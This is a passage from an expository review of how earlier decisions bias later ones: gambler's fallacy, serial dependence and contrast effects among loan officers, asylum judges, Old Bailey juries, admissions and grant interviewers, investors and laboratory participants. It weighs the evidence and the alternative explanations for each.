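Cole and colleagues built each session from four good and two bad files, using early data from the bank. The bank later revised its records, but 85% of the sessions still had exactly four good files, so an officer who expected four would usually have been right. It also meant that the merits of neighbouring files were slightly related. In a session with four good files, the chance that the next file was good was 3/5 after a good file, since three of the other five were good, and 4/5 after a bad one.

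This could create negative dependence in two ways. The simpler one requires no knowledge of the design. An approved file is more likely to be good than a rejected one, so the file after an approval is slightly more likely to be bad. The approval rates for good and bad files show how much this matters:

- Of the approved files, about 72% were good, against 54% of the rejected ones.
- The next file was therefore good about 65.7% of the time after an approval (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.72) and 69.3% of the time after a rejection (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.54), a difference of 3.6 points.
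- A good file was only 16 points more likely than a bad one to get an approval, so the chance of an approval differed by 0.036 × 0.16, or about 0.6 of a point.

The approval rates under flat pay, 86% for good files and 72% for bad ones, also imply that the design alone explains only a small part of the 8 points. When Chen and colleagues controlled for whether the current file was good, the effect under flat pay was still −7.1 points.

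The other possibility is that officers worked out the design and alternated on purpose, which could have produced a much larger effect. When the evidence in a file is weak, even a small change in expectations can change many decisions. Suppose an officer applies Bayes' rule perfectly but can tell good files from bad only as well as the rates of 78% and 62% imply. In a standard signal-detection model, lowering that officer's expectation from 69.3% to 65.7% makes an approval about 11 percentage points less likely. The observed effect is no larger than that, and controlling for the quality of the current file does not rule out this explanation.

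The pay schemes provide better evidence. An officer who understood the design should have used it when accuracy paid. Under the strongest scheme, approving a file broke even if it had a two-thirds chance of being good, so small changes in an officer's expectations should have strongly affected decisions. Under flat pay, rejecting a file was never profitable, however unlikely the officer thought it was to be good. Yet the effect appeared under flat pay and almost disappeared under the strongest scheme. Chen and colleagues add that better-educated officers should have worked out the design more quickly, but they showed less negative dependence. Deliberate use of the design is therefore an unlikely explanation.

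The same reasoning creates a difficulty for the gambler's fallacy explanation, because a mistaken expectation should also matter most near the break-even point. Chen and colleagues answer that officers paid for accuracy made more effort and so gave more weight to the file itself. Some evidence supports this. Officers agreed with one another more under the stronger schemes, and viewed each file for 3.7 minutes under the middle scheme and 3.1 under the strongest, compared with 2.8 under flat pay. However, their accuracy did not improve.

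### A pause between coin flips

Gold and Hester's coin experiment, described above, separates the effect of time from that of evidence, because the students had no case file to read. Without a break, students who needed another red took the sure points more often than those who needed black, by 56 percentage points. The difference was only 11 percentage points when the students did the word puzzles first.

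The groups had only about 30 students each, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 45 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 12 to 77 points. The result supports the idea that a streak's effect weakens as time passes or as other tasks distract people from it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the puzzles filled the whole break.

The students also bet without any evidence about the next flip, whereas a loan officer has a file on each case, which should weaken any expectation. The 56-point gap between bets therefore doesn't show how large the effect on decisions is, and a pause between real cases may help much less.

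### Attraction to the last answer

In most laboratory experiments on sequences, people show the opposite bias to the loan officers. In experiments on perception, people's judgments usually lean toward what came just before. Psychologists call the influence of earlier items or answers on a judgment "serial dependence".

In *Laws of concatenated perception* (2019), Pascucci, Mancuso and colleagues showed ten people tilted striped patches and asked them to rotate a bar to match the angle of each one. Answers leaned toward the previous patch by up to 1.3 degrees and toward the previous answer by up to 1.7 degrees. The previous answer also predicted errors in new data better than the previous patch did. In a second experiment, with ten other people and patches in the centre of their view, the leans were 1.4 and 1.5 degrees. When the researchers told people to withhold their answer to a patch,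 the next answer leaned away from that patch instead. Judgments therefore seem to be pulled toward the previous decision and pushed away from the previous patch.

Ratings show a similar pair of opposing effects. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) had 25 female students rate the attractiveness of 80 male faces twice, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each face also had an independent value, based on earlier ratings by a separate group. For every extra point a student had given the previous face, she rated the next one 0.21 points higher. For every extra point in the previous face's independent value, she rated the next one 0.23 points lower. In the terms used here, the first effect is anchoring and the second is a contrast effect.

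When 28 other students rated the sound of 40 ringtones, the results were similar. In standardised units, the last rating had a coefficient of 0.17 and the last ringtone −0.09, compared with 0.21 and −0.11 for faces. Huang and colleagues also varied the procedure:

- Showing students each face's average rating after they had answered reduced the two coefficients to 0.14 and −0.07.
- Having students say their ratings aloud, instead of pressing a key, reduced the pull of the last rating to 0.16, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Repeating the same key press may therefore explain part of the attraction.
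- When faces and ringtones alternated, the rating of a ringtone still attracted the rating of the next face, with a coefficient of 0.07, but the ringtone's own quality had no effect on it.

Attraction to the last answer and repulsion from the last item also occur together outside judgments of simple images. Morimoto and Makioka (2022), in *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins*, found both effects when people estimated the number or total value of coins on a screen. *Opposing serial effects of stimulus and choice in speech perception* (2024) reports both in a two-way choice, where listeners decided whether a spoken word contained an "o" or a "u".

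### Shuffling the items does not shuffle the answers

This pattern might have a simpler explanation, in which one judgment does not influence the next. A student's generosity may drift slowly over a session. If she rates a face higher than it deserves, she is probably in a generous phase and will probably still be in it when the next face appears. A regression would then show a positive coefficient for the previous rating. It would also show a negative one for the previous face's value, because the same rating signals less generosity if the face was attractive.

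If drift produced the result, the second coefficient should equal the first multiplied by the effect of a face's value on its own rating, with the sign reversed. In Huang and colleagues' data, the last rating had a coefficient of 0.213, and each point of value raised a face's own rating by 1.094 points, which gives a prediction of −0.233. The estimate was −0.226, so drift could account for the whole result.

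A more recent experiment, reported in *Serial dependence in time perception requires consistent motor responses* (Wu, Serçe and Shi, 2026), has the same weakness. Twenty-four people saw a patch for between half a second and two seconds. A cue then told them either to hold down a key for as long as the patch had lasted or to say whether it had lasted more or less than one second. When two trials in a row called for the same kind of answer, judgments leaned toward the last answer and away from the last duration. Both effects disappeared when the kind of answer changed.

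Wu and colleagues conclude that people store an item together with the response they made to it, and that repeating the response retrieves the item from memory. But a drift in how long someone holds down a key could also explain why the effects vanished, because it would not show up in their "longer" or "shorter" answers. For two "longer" or "shorter" judgments in a row, the two effects on the underlying tendency to answer "longer" were −0.882 and +0.884, which cancel almost exactly, as expected if drift were the cause.

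Gallagher and Benton (2024), in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, tried to separate the influence of the last angle from that of the person's answer to it by choosing each new angle to fall between the two. Errors went toward the answer, which counts against a simple attraction to the last angle. However, an error toward the answer was also an error away from the last angle, and someone with a lasting tendency to turn the bar too far would make the same errors.

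Results from yes-or-no tasks can be misleading in this way too. In *Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision*, Olianezhad, Tohidi-Moghaddam and colleagues (2019) had six people say whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The odds of a correct answer were about 28% higher when the dots moved in the direction the person had chosen last time. Anyone with a standing preference for one of the two keys would show the same advantage.

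Researchers can randomise the items but not the answers people give to them. Because the items were random, drift cannot bias the estimate of the last item's total effect on the next judgment. This effect was about zero for faces, since the two effects cancelled out, and a small attraction for the angle of a patch. The loan officers' previous decisions were not random either, but drift in how strict an officer felt would have pushed b upward, so it cannot explain a negative b and may have hidden part of the effect.

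Feigin, Baror and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices*, came closer to randomising the answers. People said whether each circle in a series was left or right of the centre of a screen. For each run of circles, usually one to nine long, the researchers chose at random whether most would be on the left or the right. They then showed a test circle that was equally likely to be on either side. The analysis covers 104 people in six versions of the task.

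In Feigin and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to judge that the test circle was on the right after a run of circles mostly on the right. The shift was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.97, with 14 people). It was smaller when people used different keys for the run and for the test circle (d = 0.54, with 22 people). It also remained when they judged the circles in the run without reporting their answers (d = 0.73, with 17 people). Pascucci and colleagues found no such shift after people withheld their answers, but in Feigin and colleagues' task any circle could be the last, so people had to reach a decision about each one.

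The shift disappeared when people judged the colour of the circles in the run and judged position only for the test circle, even when most of the circles in the run had been on one side (d = −0.02, with 32 people). The shift therefore came from earlier decisions on the same question, rather than from seeing the circles or moving a finger.

Drift cannot explain these results, because the researchers chose the direction of each run. Reasonable expectations might explain them, since if most recent circles have been on the right, it makes sense to guess that an unclear one is too. The loan officers, by contrast, knew that the files came in random order from a pool with a fixed share of good ones, so they had no reason to expect a run to continue. This difference may partly explain why the two experiments found effects in opposite directions, although no experiment has tested this directly.

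### How far back the influence goes

Many studies of perception report that items from two or three steps back still affect a judgment. Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026), in *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, show that some of these effects may not be real. If each answer leans toward the one before, an item affects its own answer, which affects the next answer, and so on. The item two steps back then seems to affect the current answer directly, even though the previous answer is the only earlier event that does.

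The team simulated experiments of 1,000 trials in which the last answer influenced the next one but nothing earlier did. For some strengths of the effect, the usual analysis still found a significant influence from two items back in as many as 65% of the simulated experiments. They propose removing the effect of the last answer first, then looking for earlier influences in what remains. This cut the rate of false findings to between 6% and 8%.

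They then applied the method to Fischer and Whitney's well-known 2014 experiment, in which four people judged the angles of patches. The estimated pull from two patches back fell from 0.90 degrees to 0.42 and was no longer significant. The new 95% confidence interval, from −1.11 to 1.96 degrees, includes both zero and the original estimate. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence for a longer-lasting influence but does not rule one out.

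This problem hardly affects the loan officers' results for the last two decisions. The comparison between yes-no and no-no holds the last decision fixed, so the earlier decision cannot affect the next one through it. Even if the last decision were not held fixed, an effect of −8 points would carry over only 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6 of a point, to the decision after next.

Older items may also bias judgments in the opposite direction. *A Bayesian and efficient observer model* (Fritsche, Spaak and de Lange, 2020) reports that judgments of angle leaned toward the last patch but away from the patch four steps back. A single coefficient for the previous item can therefore miss a slower influence with the opposite sign.

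### When one kind of case becomes rare

Earlier cases can also gradually change how people apply a category. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging in colour from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% during the series. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning people about the change in the share of blue dots, or paying them to stay consistent, did not prevent this shift.

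People also started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject harmless research proposals when unethical ones became rare. Of these laboratory tasks, judging proposals is the closest to approving or rejecting cases. A long run of acceptable proposals made people stricter, which is negative dependence spread over many decisions.

Levari and colleagues changed the mix of cases, not the previous decision, so their result is not the previous-decision effect as defined here. It could come from the last few answers, the last few items or a gradually formed sense of what is normal. It does show that a standard can shift even when cases are shuffled, if the share of good cases changes over time. Participants also had to decide for themselves what counted as blue or unethical, so a reviewer with a precise written rule might shift less.

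### Radiologists and the limits of screen tasks

Most participants in these laboratory experiments were students or other volunteers with no special training in the task. For *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (2021), however, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues recruited 15 radiologists at a conference, 13 of whom finished the experiment. On each of 255 trials, a blurred grey shape representing a tumour appeared for half a second on part of a real mammogram. The radiologist then adjusted a second shape until it matched the first.

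On average, the medically trained participants reported a shape that was shifted 13% of the way toward the one in the previous image. This happened only when the two shapes were similar and close together on the screen, and the effect faded after about ten seconds. Eleven students who did the same task showed a similar effect, so medical training does not remove this bias in perception.

But the task used little of that training. The radiologists were no more accurate than the students, with an average error of 9.2 steps on a scale of 147 shapes, compared with 8.9 for the students. Every image contained a shape, whereas most real screening images contain no cancer, and participants did not have to decide whether a patient needed further tests. Half a second is also far less time than a radiologist can take over a difficult scan. A shift in the apparent shape of a lesion would change a diagnosis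 only if the case was already borderline, and the experiment did not measure how often that happens.

Screen tasks also tend to remove the conditions that weakened the effect among loan officers. Participants get a few seconds per item instead of several minutes, the items are deliberately faint or ambiguous, and the tasks rarely reward accuracy or draw on years of experience. Such tasks can show that a mechanism exists and in which direction it biases decisions under those conditions, but the effect may differ in size or direction for a professional with a full file.

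## Court records

In the loan-officer experiment, the decisions did not affect any applicant. US immigration judges, by contrast, decide whether people who fear prison, torture or death at home may stay in the country, and a hearing typically lasts several hours. Low stakes and haste are therefore poor explanations for any effect of a judge's previous decision on the next one.

### The asylum courts

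Chen and colleagues analysed 150,357 asylum decisions made by 357 judges in 45 courthouses between 1985 and 2013. The judges had a median of eight years' experience, heard about two asylum cases a day and granted 29% of claims. They had no quotas or bonuses.

The courts' normal procedure comes close to randomizing the order of each judge's cases. Each court has about eight judges on average and assigns new cases to them at random. Each judge then hears cases in the order they were filed.

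Cases reach a judge in two ways. In an affirmative case, the applicant came forward to ask for asylum, and an asylum officer has already reviewed the claim. In a defensive case, the applicant asked for asylum only after the Department of Homeland Security apprehended them. Defensive cases make up 44% of the sample, and judges may well think of them as a separate category.

### A small average effect, concentrated in some cases

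Across all decisions, judges were about half a percentage point less likely to grant asylum after granting it in their previous case than after denying it. The effect grew as Chen and colleagues narrowed the sample. They first dropped judges who granted fewer than 20% or more than 80% of claims of the same nationality and type in their other cases. They then kept only decisions that followed another on the same day, and finally only those where both cases were affirmative or both were defensive.

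| Decisions included | Number | Effect of a previous grant, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | −0.5 | −1.1 to 0.1 |
| Without extreme judges | 80,733 | −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.3 |
| Also on the same day | 36,389 | −1.6 | −2.8 to −0.3 |
| Also of the same type | 23,990 | −3.3 | −4.8 to −1.7 |

In the last row, the effect reversed 1.6% of decisions, or about 380, but this row covers only one decision in six. For the full sample, the same formula gives about 0.2%, or one decision in 450, and the confidence interval includes zero.

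In their appendix, Chen and colleagues estimate the effect for the cases that each step removed. Extreme judges showed no effect. When the previous case was of the other type, a grant made the next grant 1.7 points more likely. That figure could be due to chance, but the 4.9-point gap between same-type and different-type pairs is hard to explain by chance. The evidence that the time between cases mattered is less clear. When the previous case came a working day earlier, the effect was −0.7 points, and the difference from same-day cases was not statistically significant.

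Streaks had a larger effect. After two grants, a judge was 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant the next claim than after two denials. Chen and colleagues call this a 19% reduction, relative to the overall grant rate of 29%. That figure is probably too high, because the 5.5-point estimate comes from the narrow sample. The coefficient of −3.3 points and reversal rate of 1.6% imply that judges in that sample granted roughly 40% to 60% of claims, so the relative reduction is closer to 9% to 14%.

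The asylum records show that similar claims got different answers depending on the decisions before them. Their main limit is that nobody knows which decisions were right, or therefore how many of the reversals were mistakes. By the formula given earlier, reversing 1.6% of decisions adds about half a percentage point to the error rate if judges are right 65% of the time, and 1.3 points if they are right 90% of the time.

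### Similar cases, close calls and newer judges

Among same-day cases of the same type, the effect was −2.0 points when the two applicants came from different countries and −6.2 when they came from the same country. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a similar earlier case comes to mind more easily. A contrast effect would produce the same pattern, since people are more likely to compare things that are alike.

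The effect was about −6.8 points for moderate judges, meaning those who granted between 30% and 70% of claims of the relevant nationality and type. This implies a reversal rate of around 3% for them. The effect was close to zero for the rest of the narrow sample. The same judge can therefore be moderate on claims from one country and extreme on claims from another. A category in which a judge grants about half of all claims probably contains more borderline cases, which are the ones an earlier decision can change.

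Part of this difference between moderate and extreme judges could be arithmetic. A judge who grants 3% of claims can't become four percentage points less likely to grant one. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model that treats each decision as the result of an underlying leaning, which can keep falling even when the grant rate is near zero. In this model, moderate judges were still clearly less likely to grant a claim after granting the previous one, while extreme judges showed no such effect.

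The effect was −4.8 points for judges with less than eight years on the bench and −1.6 points for those with more. It also weakened as individual judges gained experience, so the difference isn't simply due to the most biased judges leaving early. As with the loan officers, this doesn't show that experienced judges understand randomness any better.

### Whether the order of the cases could explain it

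The Israeli parole study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, shows the risk of inferring bias from cases that were not heard in random order. Its critics, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard and later Glöckner, argued that the order and scheduling of cases could explain much of the fall in favourable rulings it reported.

The asylum study is much less exposed to this problem. Judges did not choose the order of cases, and a surge of refugees from a war zone would put strong claims next to each other, which would create positive dependence. Chen and colleagues also predicted the strength of each claim from the applicant's nationality, type of case, family size, legal representation and whether the case warranted a written decision. By this measure, claims that followed a grant were slightly stronger than those that followed a denial, which would hide negative dependence rather than create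 it. The prediction leaves out testimony and documents, but there is no obvious reason why those would be worse after a grant if the queue is random.

Family members are a bigger worry because relatives almost always get the same decision. Chen and colleagues counted each family as one case, but they had to infer who was related. They merged applicants who shared a court, judge, hearing date, nationality, lawyer, type of case and decision, and whose hearings had the same or consecutive start times.

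A rule that uses the decision to identify families can make decisions look negatively dependent even when they aren't. Suppose two strangers from the same country have the same lawyer and consecutive hearings. The rule merges them into one case if they get the same decision but counts them as two if they get different decisions. It therefore removes some repeated decisions and keeps all the alternations.

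Chen and colleagues recognise the problem and respond that their rule is stricter than the one earlier researchers used, and that the effect also appears between applicants from different countries, whom the rule never merges. The second point supports the 2.0-point effect well, but not the 4.2 points that a shared nationality adds. If judges grant about half of claims, wrongly merging 8% of the matching pairs would be enough to create that difference. That many wrong merges seem unlikely under such a strict rule, but 2.0 points is the safer estimate.

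### Testing for quotas

To test for a self-imposed quota, Chen and colleagues control for the number of grants among the judge's last five decisions. For example, the regression compares a judge who denied three claims and then granted two with a judge who granted two of the first three and denied the last two. Both granted two of five claims, so a quota should affect them equally. The estimated effect of granting the last two claims is −5.5 points, so it matters how recent the grants were.

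A grant was 3.7 percentage points less likely after a denial and then a grant than after two denials. After a grant and then a denial, it was only 0.8 points less likely, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A simple quota would make these two figures equal, so the difference is also evidence against a quota, though only suggestive (p = 0.0503, and between 0.04 and 0.08 in other versions of the regression).

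Chen and colleagues note that judges might set themselves a daily target, which this test can't rule out as easily as a quota that runs for weeks. In their streak sample, the last case always came from the same day as the current one, but the case before that could come from the previous day, and with about two cases a day it often must have. A judge who balances each day's decisions separately would then ignore the older decision and react only to the last one. That predicts equal reductions after yes-yes and no-yes and none after yes-no. The estimates of −5.5, −3.7 and −0.8 are consistent with this, because the first two do not differ significantly, so narrow bracketing remains possible.

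The Attorney General supervises asylum judges, and some may also deny a case because they worry that several grants in a row look lenient. The loan officers had no such audience, but their decisions don't show that the judges had the same motives.

### Testing for contrast

Chen and colleagues ran the contrast test described earlier, adding the predicted strength of the previous claim to the regression. A previous grant still lowered the chance of a grant in the next case by 3.6 percentage points. With the previous decision held fixed, a previous claim one standard deviation stronger made a grant 0.7 points more likely, whereas a contrast effect would make it less likely.

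This is weaker evidence against contrast than it appears, because the predicted strength is based on a few facts in the file. Suppose two applicants from the same country both have lawyers and no relatives with them. One tells a consistent story and brings medical records, while the other contradicts herself under cross-examination. Their predicted strength may be identical, but the judge has seen a strong claim and a weak one, and will probably grant the first and deny the second. The apparent effect of the previous decision could therefore include a contrast effect that the predicted strength doesn't capture.

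In a March 2015 abstract, Chen and colleagues listed contrast among the explanations that fitted the evidence less well, but in the February 2016 version they wrote that they could not completely rule it out. The data support the later wording better.

Chen and Nagarathinam, in *The Relativity of Racial Perception*, looked for contrast in skin tone, which should have no bearing on a claim. They rated each applicant's skin tone from 1 to 8, using the average for the applicant's nationality. An applicant's chance of a grant was about 0.25 percentage points lower for each point their rating was darker than the previous applicant's. The next applicant's skin tone made no difference, as expected if judges were reacting to what they had already seen.

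This finding is interesting but fragile. The rating describes countries rather than people, so something else about the previous applicant's country could explain the effect. The effect also ran in opposite directions for different groups of applicants, and it was significant only at the 10% level once the regression included the previous decision. If it is real, it operates alongside the previous-decision effect rather than replacing it, because including both in the regression hardly changed either estimate. A previous grant still lowered the chance of another by 1.7 percentage points.

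### A reanalysis that found the opposite sign

Chen and Nagarathinam's figure of 1.7 points is a useful check on the calculation but not an independent replication, because they used the same records and Daniel Chen worked on both studies. Suter's undergraduate thesis, *Judicial Learning Curves and Their Implications* (2020), rebuilt the analysis from a separate public release of the court records. It covered 345,083 decisions from 1990 to 2019, more than twice as many as the original.

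The thesis did not reproduce the main result. Among judges in at least their fifteenth year, a grant was about 7 percentage points more likely after another grant. The estimate for first-year judges was 7.3 points lower, or about zero. Suter attributes the failure to reproduce the result to missing information about whether each case was affirmative or defensive. Immigration raids can send defensive cases to court in waves, and judges grant these less often, so denials would cluster even if no decision influenced the next.

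That is a plausible source of positive dependence, but it has to explain a large gap. Suter's regression already controlled for recent decisions by the same judge and by others in the court, which should have accounted for some of the clustering. She also took the original study's negative effect as established and did not retest it. Her thesis is therefore only weak evidence against the asylum result, but it does not confirm it either.

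The effect of experience did reappear in Suter's analysis, where the influence of a previous grant was 3.9 points less negative for judges with more than seven years' experience. Chen and colleagues had estimated a difference of 3.3 points when comparing different judges and 4.6 when comparing the same judge over time. Most of the change came in the early years, and Suter found no clear improvement after the tenth. A missing variable that raised every estimate by the same amount would not change these comparisons.

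### Juries that repeated their verdicts

Records from an older court show the opposite pattern. In *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019) studied more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in the 18th and 19th centuries. Each jury heard one trial after another, and a guilty verdict raised the chance of a guilty verdict in the next trial by at least 6.7%.

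The researchers gave each jury its own constant to allow for differences in severity. As explained earlier, this method biases the estimated dependence between verdicts downward, by around three percentage points for juries with about 30 verdicts each. The actual positive dependence may therefore be stronger than a simple version of this regression would suggest.

Even with a constant for each jury, guilty verdicts could cluster without one trial influencing the next if the court tried similar charges together or if strong prosecutions tended to come in batches. The asylum judges' random queue gives better protection against this. Verdicts could also cluster because a jury's severity drifted over the day.

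The difference could also be real. Jurors decided as a group and were not professional judges, so an earlier verdict may have been their best guide to how much evidence was enough. An asylum judge with eight years' experience needs such a guide less. This is only a guess, but it fits the theory of a moving bar.

### Sentences after milder and graver crimes

Contrast is easier to look for in sentencing, where the seriousness of the other cases is on record. In an experiment by Pepitone and DiNubile (1976), people who had read about very serious crimes judged other crimes to be less severe. Most such experiments use invented cases and participants who are not judges.

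Leibovitch (2016), in *Relative Judgments*, found a similar pattern among real judges. When courts assign cases at random, some judges get more serious cases than others. Judges with less serious caseloads treated a given case more severely than judges with more serious ones. Leibovitch (2017), in *Punishing on a Curve*, argues that if judges grade each crime against the others they see, a court that handles only minor offences will punish them more harshly than a general court would.

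These results concern a judge's whole caseload, so they don't show how the last case affected the next decision. They are closer to the experiment in which people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. A judge could adjust their standard over hundreds of cases and also react separately to the most recent one.

A recent murder case may instead make a judge's next sentences harsher. Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, examined 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois. He compared judges who had just sentenced someone for first-degree murder with judges in the same courthouse who had not. In the ten days after a murder sentencing, the first group's sentences for other crimes were 97 days longer than expected, or 13% of the average sentence. Over the following 90 days the difference shrank to 37 days. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants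 of the same race as the murderer.

Sentences became longer after a murder case. If contrast were the main influence, they should have become shorter, because other crimes would have seemed milder. Srinivasan calls the result "anchoring-like", because a very long sentence seems to raise later ones. He can't separate this from the effects of fear, anger or a temporary belief that violent crime is common. The cases themselves may also have changed, since the share of serious felonies among the judges' cases was two percentage points higher just after a murder sentencing. Srinivasan controls for the class of felony, but judges may have put off the worst cases within a class until the murder case was over. He calculates his margins of error as if all sentences were independent, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

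Murder sentences are rare and extreme, so they are not typical previous decisions. Srinivasan's method can't measure the effect of ordinary cases, because those come too often to leave a clean period for comparison. A long sentence also gives the judge a number to anchor on, while a grant of asylum does not, which may be one reason the two courts show opposite effects. That difference would not explain the Old Bailey results, because juries there chose between two answers, as asylum judges do, but tended to repeat the last one.

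## Records of interviews, ratings and hospital admissions

Court records contain a judge's last decision but little about how strong the last case seemed, which makes contrast hard to detect. Interviewers and sports judges usually give scores, and several of them often assess the same person independently. Researchers studying one reviewer's next judgment can then use the other reviewers' scores to measure the quality of the previous candidate.

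### Scores from earlier the same day

Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, studied 9,323 interviews that 31 interviewers held with applicants to an American business school between 2000 and 2009. Interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. Each extra point in an interviewer's average so far that day lowered the next score by 0.12 points, or by 0.09 after controls for the applicant's test results, work experience and written application. When that average was one standard deviation higher (0.75 points), the next applicant's score fell by about 0.075 points. An applicant would need about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admissions test, to make up for that.

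Nobody had randomised the order of the interviews, but applicants who followed high scores had similar test results and work experience to those who followed low scores, so strong and weak applicants do not seem to have alternated. The regression gave each interviewer a separate constant, which can make successive scores look negatively related when they are not. To check, Simonsohn and Gino reshuffled each interviewer's interviews across days 100 times. The average coefficient in the reshuffled data was −0.002, so this bias was negligible.

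Simonsohn and Gino attribute the effect to narrow bracketing, the attempt to balance each day's results separately. Their main evidence comes from ratings of five narrower qualities, such as communication and teamwork. They argue that contrast with earlier applicants should affect these ratings at least as much as the overall score, because the difference between an eloquent applicant and an inarticulate one is easy to notice. None of the five showed a statistically significant effect. But the estimate for their average was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.03. That range includes the effect on the overall score, so the data don't show that the effect on the narrower ratings was different.

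The coefficient on the day's average also became more negative, from −0.03 at the second interview to −0.08 at the third and −0.10 at the fourth. Simonsohn and Gino had predicted this, because an imbalance should bother interviewers more near the end of the day. But the coefficient could change in much the same way if every earlier score point lowered the next score by a constant 0.03. Raising the average of three earlier scores by one point would then add three points in total and lower the next score by 0.09.

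Gino received the data from a former employee of the school and passed them to Simonsohn. In 2023, after questions arose about data in other papers by Gino, Simonsohn checked the files. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's collaborators describe the origins of their data, he reported that he had found no indication of tampering. He called the check partial, and the admissions office no longer had access to the original records.

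### Interviews with an independent measure of quality

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 for jobs and internships at a consulting company. Unlike the business school data, their data had a nearly random order and included other people's ratings of the same candidates. Each grant interviewer saw twelve candidates over two days, on a fixed schedule that matched people by ID number. The company's interviewers typically saw three candidates a day, in an order set by the personnel department. Neither organisation had a quota for a single day or workshop.

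Three people assessed each candidate separately. For each interviewer they studied, Radbruch and Schiprowski measured a candidate's quality by averaging the other two assessors' scores. Those two assessors had seen different candidates beforehand, so any contrast effects in their scores should not distort the comparison.

The better the previous candidate was by this measure, the lower the current candidate's rating. The previous candidate's quality had about a quarter as much influence as the current candidate's own in the grant interviews, and almost half as much in the job interviews.

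The votes followed the same pattern. A yes for one candidate lowered the chance of a yes for the next by 5.7 percentage points in the grant interviews and 13.1 points in the job interviews. Since interviewers said yes to 37% of grant candidates and 31% of job candidates, the formula given earlier implies that the effect reversed about 2.7% of grant votes and 5.6% of job votes.

The effect was probably larger in the job interviews because their series were shorter. In the grant interviews, the effect fell from about 10 points for the second and third candidates to about 3 points for the last three.

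Combining three assessments did not remove the bias. A candidate's chance of winning the grant fell by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25%, for each interviewer who had said yes to their previous candidate. The chance of a job offer fell by six to seven points, from an average of 29%.

### Contrast or a mistaken expectation

Even when the previous vote was the same, a better previous candidate lowered the next candidate's rating. This fits a contrast effect, but it also fits a version of the gambler's fallacy in which people expect an unusually poor case after an unusually good one.

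Ratings of separate skills help to distinguish contrast with the previous candidate from a belief that a weaker candidate is due. At the consulting company, a higher cognitive score for one candidate lowered the next candidate's cognitive score almost three times as much as a higher leadership and teamwork score did (coefficients of −0.096 and −0.035). An interviewer who only believed a weaker candidate was due should mark down both kinds of skill, wherever the last candidate excelled. Leadership and teamwork scores also fell more after a high score for the same skills than after a high cognitive score (−0.065 and −0.035), but chance could explain that difference.

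A vote also affected the next one more when the two candidates were similar. In the grant interviews, Radbruch and Schiprowski counted how many characteristics two candidates shared, such as gender and field of study. The effect of the previous vote was about 8 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate before that did, and about 2 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one less.

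The effect roughly halved when interviews were at least an hour apart and almost vanished overnight. Time was not the only factor, since a vote from 45 to 90 minutes earlier had more influence if the interviewer had seen nobody in between. Radbruch and Schiprowski's explanation is that interviewers compare each candidate with those who come to mind, and that a more recent or more similar candidate makes the others less likely to come to mind.

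The effect was just as large among interviewers with more past workshops or interview days, whereas more experienced asylum judges showed a smaller effect. This makes it less likely that the interviewers were still learning what standard to apply. Two yeses in a row also had no larger effect than one, which counts against the simple urn model of the gambler's fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski acknowledge that more complicated versions of the model could explain parts of the results.

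Separately, a candidate got a lower rating if the interviewer's other candidates were better overall, even if the interviewer met them later. Grant interviewers could revise their ratings at the end, and may have done so to keep them balanced or because they had learned what standard to expect.

The business school study may have measured mainly this group effect, because it used the average of all the day's earlier scores. In the grant interviews, the immediately preceding candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate, and averaging would hide much of that difference. An interviewer's mood could also have raised or lowered all of a day's ratings together, hiding contrast in the narrower ratings.

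### Investors and speed daters

Share prices give some evidence of what people expect before they see the next case, which helps to distinguish contrast from the gambler's fallacy. Hartzmark and Shue (2017), in *A Tough Act to Follow*, examined 75,897 earnings announcements by US companies between 1984 and 2013. They measured how far each company's earnings per share were above or below analysts' forecasts, relative to the share price. They then compared how investors responded to equally good news depending on how good the news from large companies had been the day before.

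The company's return over three trading days was about 0.55 percentage points lower when the previous day's news was in the best tenth than when it was in the worst tenth. The order of announcements isn't random, but companies usually schedule them weeks ahead, so it should have little to do with how good the news is. The difference disappeared within 50 trading days, as it should if investors had made a mistake.

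Shares in companies about to report did not move when the earlier good news came out, only when those companies announced their own earnings. If investors had expected bad news to follow good, the shares would have fallen immediately. Hartzmark and Shue therefore conclude that investors misjudged the news itself and had not expected it to be worse. This is good evidence of contrast, but not of a previous-decision effect, because investors were comparing the news with earlier news, not with an earlier decision.

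In a speed-dating experiment that Hartzmark and Shue cite, people were less likely to say yes to someone if they had just met a more attractive partner. Only recent partners mattered, which counts against the idea that people were keeping to a quota of yeses. This contrast effect was larger for partners of moderate attractiveness, as one would expect if contrast mainly changes borderline decisions, and it weakened somewhat as people met more partners.

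Contrast may not affect every reviewer or candidate equally. Almost all of the speed-dating effect came from men's decisions, and Kessler, Low and Shan found that when employers evaluated résumés, a contrast effect favoured white male candidates of low quality.

### Diving scores and the problem of a fixed order

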